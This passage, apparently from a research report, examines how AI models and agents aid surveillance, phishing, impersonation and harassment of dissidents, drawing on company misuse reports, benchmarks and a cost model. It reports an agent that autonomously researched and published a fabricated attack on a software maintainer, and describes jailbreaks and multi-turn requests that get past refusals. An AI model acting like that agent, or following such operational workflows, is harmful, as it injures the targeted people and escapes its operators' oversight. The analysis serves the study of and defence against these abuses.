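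Accurate details about a target make a message more persuasive. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of information about them. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% when the model was given only their workplace to 43.0% when it was also given their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Mistakes made some emails recognizable as fake, including one that told a participant to bring lesson plans, which the participant never used. False statements in a dossier, like those in Chen and colleagues' profiles, could therefore protect a target by exposing the sender.

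The participants knew they were judging phishing emails, so their answers do not predict how they would treat such emails in a real inbox. They had also supplied the details that an outsider would have to find, including the colleague's name.

A message may not need many true details to be convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write emails based on people's public Instagram posts. Participants in their user study found these less suspicious than real phishing emails. Each email typically included only one or two facts about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented most of the other names and places. The models' emails may have seemed less suspicious partly because they were better written.

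### What persuasion experiments add

Researchers who study political persuasion also disagree about personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates they gave GPT-4 personal information about its opponent. With that information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human debater.

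Those figures compare an AI that has personal information with people who do not, so they do not isolate the effect of the information. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives a better idea of that effect. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3% over human debaters, a difference that could have been due to chance. With it, the increase was 81.7%. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests the information raised the odds by about half, with a wide margin of error.

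Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect from personalisation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults and compared the same kind of AI with and without information about the person. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, about 20 times what personalisation added. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

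The larger experiments deserve more weight on how much more persuasive personal information makes political arguments, because they test this directly on far more people. They do not rule out bigger effects from other kinds of information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and notes that most of this research concerns public policy and Western participants.

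Personal details also serve a different purpose in deception than in argument. Someone arguing about taxes gains little from knowing their opponent's age, because it has no bearing on whether the argument is right. In a deception, the detail helps show who is writing, so a message that mentions last Tuesday's meeting seems to come from somebody who was there. The small effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are therefore weak evidence of whether a coworker's name will get someone to open a file.

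They also found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and this result may carry over better. Gressel and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of an AI's ability to win trust comes from replying attentively. It can do this without a dossier because the target supplies the personal details during the conversation.

### Recruiting in Syrian Arabic

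Unlike these experiments, Anthropic's case GTG-14010 involved people who had reason to fear a government. It began with the Uyghur chat-group messages described earlier. The operator, aligned with the Chinese government, was interested in ethnic Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army, in units that China designates as terrorist. Spying on foreign soldiers is closer to ordinary espionage than to repressing critics, but the same operator also monitored Uyghur journalists in the diaspora.

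The operator spoke no Arabic and used Claude at each stage of the approach:

1. Claude turned the messages into profiles in Chinese and looked for people whom an approach might sway, because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China.
2. It scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted opening messages in the Syrian dialect.
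3. It played the part of an Arabic-speaking expert and checked the dialect, the military vocabulary and the psychology of the messages.
4. As people replied, it translated their answers and advised the operator on how to continue.
5. It wrote up the results, probably for a case officer to take over.

The approach lasted several days and included offers of payment for information about the units. Without AI, it would have taken an Arabic linguist, someone who knew the Syrian military and an analyst to write the reports. Anthropic considers this case the most operationally mature of its surveillance cases and believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

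The human operator stayed involved throughout, and the model replaced the specialists who would have supported them. The quality check was weak because a model that gets an Arabic phrase slightly wrong may well approve it on review, and an operator who cannot read Arabic would not notice. Anthropic calls the outreach credible but does not report whether any recipients agreed to inform or recognized the false identity.

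AI can find dissidents who have family in Xinjiang, but only the Chinese authorities can use those relatives as leverage, because carrying out the threat takes a police force that can reach them.

### A cloned activist

The deception in GTG-84006 relied on an existing friendship. Anthropic links this operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), the exiled opposition group, and its political front. At least four participants worked for the front's official media. Anthropic suspects the operation was centrally directed but could not verify to what extent.

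The operators had a Claude-based AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his writing style. They told it in Persian that it was now that person. It then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A human impersonator reading one post every twenty seconds would need about 47 hours to read them all, and would still have to imitate the style in every reply.

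The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran. Separately, they collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside the country by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

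The agent worked more independently here than in the Syrian case. It kept long-term memory files with instructions on matters such as approved sources and banned words, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. People still supervised the wider operation, with a committee approving material and staff correcting it.

The MEK is not a state, so this was not transnational repression, though the methods were much the same. The group wanted to influence and recruit people, and Anthropic does not report that anyone came to harm. But people in Iran take a risk when they talk politics with a trusted friend abroad, and these contacts were unknowingly taking that risk for strangers who kept files on them. If the Iranian authorities obtained those files, they would have a list of people who had discussed politics with the opposition and a record of what they said.

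## Harassment campaigns against one person

An operative who befriends an exile under a false name hopes that the exile never finds out. Harassment only works if someone notices it: the target, people the target knows, or a platform that can restrict the target's account. A full campaign combines several kinds of work:

- writing abuse, varied enough to look like the opinion of many people
- fabricating evidence, such as forged documents and doctored pictures
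- posting from many accounts
- impersonating the target, or an official whom the target has reason to fear
- mass reporting
- doxxing, which means publishing private details such as a home address
- sending messages directly to the target

Language models can write abuse, fake documents and private messages in almost any quantity. Posting, impersonation and mass reporting also need accounts. Someone has to create or buy these, and platforms keep closing them. Doxxing needs true information, so it depends on the quality of the dossier on the target.

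### "Cyber special operations"

The fullest inside account of such work comes from one ChatGPT user's editing requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI banned the account.

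According to one status report, 300 operators worked on these campaigns in the user's province. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. A team of that size in each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level divisions would mean more than 9,000 operators, but OpenAI says only that there were "at least hundreds". For comparison, the American complaint about the "912" task force names 34 officers. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user counted millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones.

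Over time, the user mentioned more than 100 tactics, grouped into themes such as attacking critics' legitimacy, pressuring them psychologically and exploiting platforms. Operators trolled dissidents' posts, flooded conversations with irrelevant material, stirred up quarrels among dissidents, hacked livestreams and targeted families.

Some tactics required police officers to act in person. Officers in China might make false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the photos online as if the posters were genuine.

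The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork, mostly with open-weight models on their own computers. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with an image-recognition program. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the posts it found online did not seem to come from its models. The user suggested that some of the false complaints to platforms had included AI-generated "screenshots", which would be the most direct use of AI against a target.

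CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* places the case in a common pattern, in which operators use AI for limited tasks to amplify what they were already doing. The agency's staffing fits this pattern, since it still employs 300 people in one province and has not replaced them with agents, although each may get more done than before.

### Which claims OpenAI could check

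In one prompt, the user claimed that operators had spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death by making a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posting them in bulk. OpenAI found an October 2023 report by Voice of America's Chinese service that described such a wave of posts that August. It also found an X account that called itself Jie's funeral committee and had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023. OpenAI doesn't mention any sign of AI in this operation, and an ordinary photo editor would have been enough to make the images.

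Another target was Hui Bo, a critic on X. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. The user claimed that this led X to restrict the real account. On 29 November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted the account, which had about 11,000 followers, and that a search for Hui's name brought up imitations instead. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints, and only X would know whether they caused the restriction.

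The user described several other operations, some of which left public traces.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A website published private details of more than 20 dissidents | A site whose logo carried the exact name the user gave, and which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in May 2024 |
| Fake accounts took leading dissidents' identities on the platform Bluesky before the dissidents could move there | Five imitations of Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches imitating two other critics |
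| One smear campaign targeted three dissidents at once | Matching posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and other sites from about mid-2023, always naming the same three people |
| More than 50 fake accounts attacked a pro-Taiwan account on X, and operators sent its owner terrorist images and filed false complaints | No matching activity; the account was still active on 30 November 2025 |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law | No public trace |
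| Operators forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to take something down | No public trace; a Chinese official reportedly said that the attempt was never completed but showed potential |

The matches are most convincing where the user gave a rare detail, such as the name of the website. They show that someone carried out these operations, but they don't confirm the number of staff or the effects on the targets. CyberScoop points out that all the inside information comes from a single account. Its user also had reasons to exaggerate.

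The user also reported that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely because of the harassment. OpenAI says these claims "should not be taken lightly" but could not verify them. Hui's account was restricted but still active at the end of November 2025.

Most of the operations with a known date took place in 2023 and 2024, and people could have done all of them by hand. So the case is better evidence of what a police force wants to do to its critics than of what AI agents have added. But most of the work consists of small, repetitive keyboard tasks, many of which an agent could do.

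### An audience of one

In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to turn the Japanese public against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

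Hardly anyone saw the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI traced one of its hashtags and found YouTube videos with no more than four views and posts on X that typically got no response. The campaign's most popular picture on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Takaichi won a landslide election victory in early 2026, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

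Small audiences were normal for these teams. In one update, the user reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. It is not clear that AI will change this. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

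Harassment needs only one reader, its target. Suppose an operation publishes 100 posts and each gets a single view. Posts about Takaichi would go almost unnoticed in Japan, which has more than 120 million people. But if the posts are replies to one exile who views them all, that person has read 100 insults.

OpenAI found an X account that had targeted both Takaichi and Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". Over five days in January 2025, it posted nine replies to one of Li's tweets, insulting him and a human rights group whose study he had quoted. It was then inactive until 19 November, when it posted six tweets against Takaichi. The replies could have served their purpose even if only Li saw them, but the tweets would have achieved nothing without readers.

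A target can block accounts or filter replies, but nine insults could still affect a minor critic more than a famous one, because a person with 200 followers probably reads every reply, while someone with a very large following may never notice nine more. The cost of an operator's time used to protect minor critics from this kind of harassment.

Private messages and replies also need fewer accounts than a public campaign. Faking a trend takes enough accounts to look like a crowd and to outlast the platform's deletions. An abusive message has its effect once the target reads it, even if the platform closes the sender's account an hour later. Doxxing can also succeed with a tiny audience if one reader is willing to go to the target's address.

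Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, told reporters that the Chinese effort was "industrialized" and aimed to hit critics "with everything, everywhere, all at once", according to Axios. That description fits the range of tactics better than their reach.

### Refusing to insult Li Ying

Li was targeted again, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. The first probably belonged to the social media team of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. It mainly posted comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices in the United States, but it also targeted Chinese people overseas.

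These users asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him, aimed at his team's X account. The models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The users also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. They did get help with more ordinary office work, such as extracting usernames, formatting lists of links and editing work reports. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

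The second group wrote like people from China's public security system, and one user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. The group generated large batches of short comments in Chinese, some of which harassed dissidents. It often specified the number and length of the comments and asked for a colloquial tone. OpenAI reports no refusal of these requests. It does not explain the difference, which may arise because a request for 50 casual comments on a political subject resembles legitimate work, while a request for an insult aimed at a named person is easy to recognise.

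OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The scale is useful for assessing propaganda, but it is a poor measure of harassment, because a campaign that reached only one dissident and drove them offline would also get the lowest rating.

*生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language digest by the anoni.net community, summarises a case from Anthropic's September report in which an operation planned mass reporting of journalists at exile media, with bots to amplify the campaign. Anthropic's model Claude refused several of the operation's requests, including one to generate false personas in bulk. According to the digest, Anthropic describes the mass reporting as a plan and does not say that anyone carried it out.

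### Tests of agents as harassers

Researchers have also measured how readily agents harass someone when told to. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), an early test, contains 110 openly malicious tasks, ten in each of eleven categories, including harassment. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight simulated tools, such as a search engine or an email program, often in a particular order. The agent gets partial credit for each step it completes.

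The models of the time differed widely. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and scored 82.2%, GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, Claude's refusals fell to 16.7% and its score rose to 68.7%, so it was still competent once it complied. These figures are only a rough guide to harassment because they are averages over all eleven categories, and refusal rates varied between them.

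GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task, made the first tool call, and then wrote a respectful message instead of the derogatory one it had been told to write. An operator using such an agent for a harassment campaign would have to check its messages rather than leave it unattended.

A real harasser reacts to what the victim says. To test this kind of exchange, *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used two agents, a harasser and a victim, in conversations of up to ten turns. The opening messages came from artificial dialogues based on real abusive posts from Twitter and Instagram. Another model then classified each of the harasser's messages as one of eight types of harassment or as a refusal.

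The researchers used Google's closed model Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest version, the harasser received only a role and a goal. In others, it also had earlier abusive conversations in its memory, or instructions to plan its tactics before replying. The researchers also fine-tuned both models, training them further on abusive dialogues.

| Version of the harasser | Gemini: success | Gemini: refusals | Llama: success | Llama: refusals |
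|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and goal only | 39.4% | 24.7% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| Abusive memory | 99.6% | 8.0% | 64.2% | 10.6% |
| Planning, first method | 81.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% | 12.6% |
| Planning, second method | 98.5% | 16.9% | 61.1% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 99.4% | 5.2% | 96.9% | 1.1% |

Gemini resisted better than Llama at first, but a memory full of abuse removed almost all of its resistance. An agent that harasses one person for weeks builds up this kind of memory. Memory and planning had little effect on Llama, but fine-tuning had a large effect, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it.

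Fine-tuning raised Gemini's success rate by 60 percentage points when the model had only a role and a goal. Padhi and colleagues' summary of their results is a little misleading because it compares versions with planning, where the fine-tuned Gemini reached 99.33% and the untuned one 98.46%, which makes fine-tuning look pointless.

The two models also behaved differently as the conversation went on. With memory or planning, the share of untuned Gemini's messages that were insults rose from about 48% in the first turn to about 73% in the fifth. Untuned Llama's share fell from about 41% to about 13% as it started to refuse or change the subject. After fine-tuning, Llama's share rose instead, from 42% to 68%. A test of only the first message would therefore have missed much of untuned Gemini's abuse and overestimated how long untuned Llama would keep producing insults.

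Most of the abuse was insults and hostile language, which require no knowledge of the victim. Threats, blackmail and intimidation were much rarer in Llama (at most 4% without fine-tuning and 15% with it) than in Gemini, where they reached 49% with planning. For an exile, a threat matters more than an insult, especially if it mentions the right street. The experiment did not test abuse based on a dossier about the victim.

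The test also used another copy of a model as the victim, and a model judged the results, so the success rates measure whether an agent will write abuse, not whether the abuse would hurt or silence anyone. Both models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. But a police force can keep using an old model, and writing insults does not require a very capable one.

Newer work suggests that tests using a single request understate what agents will do. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) spread requests from AgentHarm scenarios over several turns, adapting each message to the agent's previous answer. The agents completed substantially more of the illicit tasks than they did after a single request. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies of live agents, includes one about libel within a community of agents and another in which an agent refused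 to help send emails under a forged sender address.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, apparently without instructions to do so. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, writes that an account on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted a small improvement to the library, which Shambaugh recognised as the work of an AI agent and rejected. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

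The agent first went through Shambaugh's earlier contributions to the project, then assembled them into a story that attacked his motives, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. The agent carried out several steps of a campaign. It gathered information, drew conclusions about Shambaugh's character, wrote them up, published them under its own identity and made sure he saw them.

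Shambaugh investigated the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his website, The Shamblog. With help from a reader, he reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. A person could not have kept up that rhythm, but someone could still have told the agent what to write.

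The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own, denied commissioning the post or reading it before it appeared, and apologised to Shambaugh. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator supervised the agent day to day with replies of five to ten words. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally, and then let it run for six days after the attack without explaining why.

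The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The instructions were for the agent to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right and defend free speech, but not to be unpleasant to people. The file contained no jailbreak and no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator was not sure when some of the more combative lines were added.

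In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while pretending to be an agent. The first explanation fits the evidence that the research and writing happened too fast for a person, and that the agent later apologised and did not attack anyone else. It is less certain because the operator is anonymous, had a reason to play down their own part, and has not released full logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" agent and notes that people had recently posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

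The attack took the operator little effort, whether or not they ordered it. If the agent acted alone, it took none of the operator's time, and if the operator ordered it, a short instruction was enough to get research and a long personal attack within hours. Shambaugh similarly argues that, whoever was responsible, personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace.

The technology site Ars Technica covered the incident but had to retract its article because a reporter had used AI, which made up quotations from Shambaugh. Within days, he had to correct both the agent's account of him and a news article about the incident.

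Shambaugh calls himself unusually well prepared. He knew how such agents worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and had several hours that day to write a reply. He also knew that the post did not come from an obsessive person who might come to his house. A dissident who receives a similar text cannot rule that out. Even if an agent wrote every word, the people running it may have officers near the dissident's parents.

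Tracing the agent's operator would help, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to do it. An authority places a marker in material that the agent will read, and the marker leads back to the owner. The paper's list of possible abuses includes harassment of a former partner and blackmail of a former employer. The method would presumably do little against a ministry that runs a model on its own computers and keeps its own records.

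Nobody seems to keep a systematic count of such incidents. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

### Swarms, forecast and observed

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast that coordinated "swarms" of agents could harass politicians, dissidents, journalists and others with abuse tailored to each person. Thousands of invented personas would adapt to the target's responses while appearing spontaneous. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone distinguished the campaign from real criticism.

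They say this may happen under certain conditions, such as when platforms reward coordinated messages, but they don't claim that it has happened. The cases described so far can be compared with their five-part definition of a swarm.

| Feature of a swarm | Nearest documented case |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist, which had long-term memory but played only one person |
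| Shared goals with varied tone and content | The Chinese "cyber special operations", where people did the coordinating |
| Adaptation in real time | The same Iranian case, in live conversations; no documented group of agents adjusted its abuse together |
| Little human oversight | MJ Rathbun, if the operator's account is true |
| Use of several platforms | The "cyber special operations", on more than 300 foreign platforms |

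Each of the five features exists somewhere, but no documented harassment campaign combines them all. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*). They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply local knowledge, credibility and judgement while models supply volume, translation and consistent personas.

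Real operations have moved some way in this direction. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, summarises a New York Times investigation from September 2026. The investigation found that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used agents to create fake accounts and automate posts and engagement. These were political influence campaigns, and the summary does not mention attacks on individual critics. But the groups could use the accounts against a single person with little extra work.

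Harassment may also not require a swarm, because a few dozen hostile accounts can overwhelm one person's replies even if that person knows that one operator runs them all.

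## What a campaign costs per target

The prices given so far each cover one task, such as four cents for a phishing email or a few dollars for an attempt to identify the person behind an anonymous account. A police bureau running a whole campaign also pays for its systems, for staff to do what the models cannot, and for the time those staff spend on the wrong people.

### The cost formula

For each person it correctly targets, the bureau pays

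cost per target = F/N + Σ(h × w + c) + v × (1 − P)/P

- F is the fixed cost, which stays the same however many people the bureau targets. It covers software, servers, purchased data and training.
- N is the number of people the bureau targets correctly.
- h is the number of hours people spend on one step, and w is their hourly wage.
- c is the computing cost of that step, including a share of the cost of screening people who turn out to be of no interest.
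- Σ means adding up these costs over all six steps, from gathering traces to harassment.
- v is the cost of checking one false lead, and P is precision. The fraction (1 − P)/P is the number of false leads for each correct one. At 90% precision there is one for every nine correct leads, and at 10% there are nine for each.

Fixed costs add more per target when a campaign has fewer targets. i-Soon's software for hacking X accounts, priced at $100,000, would add $100,000 per target in a campaign against one person, but $100 per target if the buyer used it against 1,000 people.

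Wages also vary. i-Soon's technicians earned roughly $5 to $7 an hour, while Bankston and Soltani estimate that an FBI agent earns about $50. Saving an hour of work can therefore be worth ten times as much to one agency as to another.

### Current model prices

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English. The last column of the table gives the estimated cost of assessing one of the 37,000-word cases in Anthropic's protest-movement test, assuming the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 30,000, including its reasoning.

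| Model | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | One case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.02 |

The prices of Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and Luna's comes from another OpenAI price list. The other two prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* and Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026).

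Paying a person to read the same case for two and a half hours costs $50 at $20 an hour, or $12.50 at $5 an hour. The most expensive model in the table costs about an eighth of the lower figure. Agents that search the web cost more because they read more, but OpenAI charges only one cent per search. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that the model has already processed, which lowers the cost of an agent that rereads the same file at every step.

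Some operators pay even less. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop spyware for use against people in Iran. In another case, criminals ran attacks for about three weeks with an access key stolen from one of their victims, who was presumably charged for the usage. A bureau that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays no charge per token but has to buy the hardware. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the hardware to run it would be a substantial fixed cost.

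Computing costs matter more when an agency screens a large population, because it pays for every account the model reads. In the earlier example, an agency looks for 1,000 critics among 1,000,000 accounts. Its system finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 9,990 other people. If the model reads 5,000 tokens of each person's posts and writes 500, the search costs $750 with GPT-6 Luna, or 83 cents per critic found. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it costs $60,000, or $67 per critic found.

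Analysts then check the flagged accounts. At $20 an hour and 13 minutes per account, each check costs $4.33. There are eleven false leads for every critic, which add $48 per critic. The total per critic is about $53 with Luna and $119 with Astra. If analysts had read all million accounts and missed nobody, each critic would have cost about $4,300. The cheaper model cuts that about 80-fold, and false leads account for 90% of what remains. The calculation assumes that both models make the same mistakes, which favors Luna.

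*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models change the economics of cybercrime, reports a search of a million public images for sensitive financial documents. The model flagged 210 images, but only 12 showed such documents. At about one cent per image searched, each of the 12 cost more than $800 to find.

Carlini and colleagues also used half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company. A model that read the emails detected that one employee was having an affair with a coworker. Processing all the emails with that model would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, or tens of dollars per employee. i-Soon charged at least $10,000 to steal one inbox, so having a model read the emails would add little to the price.

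Models also keep getting cheaper. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 did at launch and was better at finding passwords in the Enron emails. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5. But once the computing cost of a case falls to a dollar or two, further price cuts save little compared with the wages of the people still involved.

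### How much faster a campaign gets

Suppose models can take over a share p of the hours in a campaign and do that work s times as fast. The whole campaign then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

In Anthropic's protest-movement test, the model took 11 minutes on a case that a person would need two and a half hours to read, which gives a rough value of about 13.6 for s. Nobody has measured p for a whole campaign, and the shares in this table are illustrative. The campaign in the table takes 100 hours without AI.

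| Share the model takes over | Hours with the model | Speed-up | Hours if the model took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 1.9 times | 50 |
| 70% | 35 | 2.8 times | 30 |
| 95% | 12 | 8.3 times | 5 |
| 99% | 8 | 12.1 times | 1 |

A bureau whose model does 70% of a 100-hour job would save more time by giving the model more of the work than by buying a faster one. People still work for 30 hours and the model takes about 5, so even an infinitely fast model would save only those 5 hours. Raising the model's share to 80% would save 9.

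The two and a half hours cover only reading. If a full analysis took a person ten hours, s would be about 55. The campaign would then take 31 hours instead of 35 if p is 70%, and 7 instead of 12 if p is 95%. Uncertainty about s therefore matters much less than uncertainty about p, unless the model does nearly all the work.

The last column is also the better guide to labour costs, because the time a model spends working adds nothing to a bureau's wage bill if its analysts have other work to do meanwhile.

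There is some evidence about the share of human labour that AI can replace in single steps of a campaign. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial, correcting the AI's work took people about 90% less time than doing everything by hand. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, most of the labour went into chatting with victims, which a model can also do. Both steps consist almost entirely of reading and writing. The share is lower for a campaign that includes visits to the target's parents.

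### The work left to people

People still have to choose the targets. In the hacking cases Anthropic examined, it found that people picked whom to attack and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In the Russian espionage operation that took over WhatsApp accounts, the human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work. Choosing targets takes little time when a superior provides a list, but much more when officials have to decide which of 10,000 flagged people are worth pursuing.

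Checking takes more time as the number of leads grows. An agency can skip it, which reduces v to zero in the formula, but the harm then falls on the people it wrongly accuses. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of criminals' attempts fail because the model invented something, the criminals lose only about 10% of the value. A police force that does not care whom it frightens can accept such errors too.

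Fake accounts need continuing work and money because platforms delete them. Anthropic describes an operation that built and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, and links it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Claude could write the posts, but the operator also had to fund the network.

Acting offline is the most expensive part of a campaign. Five American agents following someone on foot for eight hours cost $2,000, by Bankston and Soltani's figures. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify an anonymous user, so $2,000 would buy 500 to 2,000 attempts. Following the person also takes 40 hours of work that a language model cannot do.

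### More targets, more pressure or new actors

An office with 10,000 working hours a year can run 100 campaigns of 100 hours each. If AI cuts each campaign to 35 hours, the office can target about 285 people, and if it cuts each to 12 hours, about 830. The office could instead use the saved hours to do more to each of the original 100 targets, or it could dismiss most of its staff, so a lower cost per target does not by itself show how many more people a state will pursue.

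According to Carlini and colleagues, attackers used to be able to put great effort into one valuable victim or make a crude attack on millions, but could almost never do both. Ordinary people therefore had little reason to fear a targeted attack from a capable adversary. Language models weaken this trade-off because they can adapt the attack to each victim without human help.

When costs fall, an agency adds people it previously considered not worth the effort, such as someone who runs a small chat group. In another Iranian case, an operator who was also writing software for state systems exported the data of a private Telegram group with 244 members and analysed it the same day. Anthropic does not say who the members were, but a group that small would seldom have justified custom software.

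Minority languages used to add a fixed cost, since an agency needed new staff or tools for each one. When Carlini and colleagues translated a set of emails into other languages, a conventional search tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English, while a language model's results varied by about 6%. They did not test smaller languages such as Uyghur or Tibetan.

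The operation linked to the Emirates shows how many things one operator can now do at once. According to Anthropic, a single person compiled detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and prepared others on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. The same person also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the testimony or files reached their intended audiences. These targets were prominent enough to attract attention even when such work cost more, so the example shows more being done to each target rather than more people being targeted.

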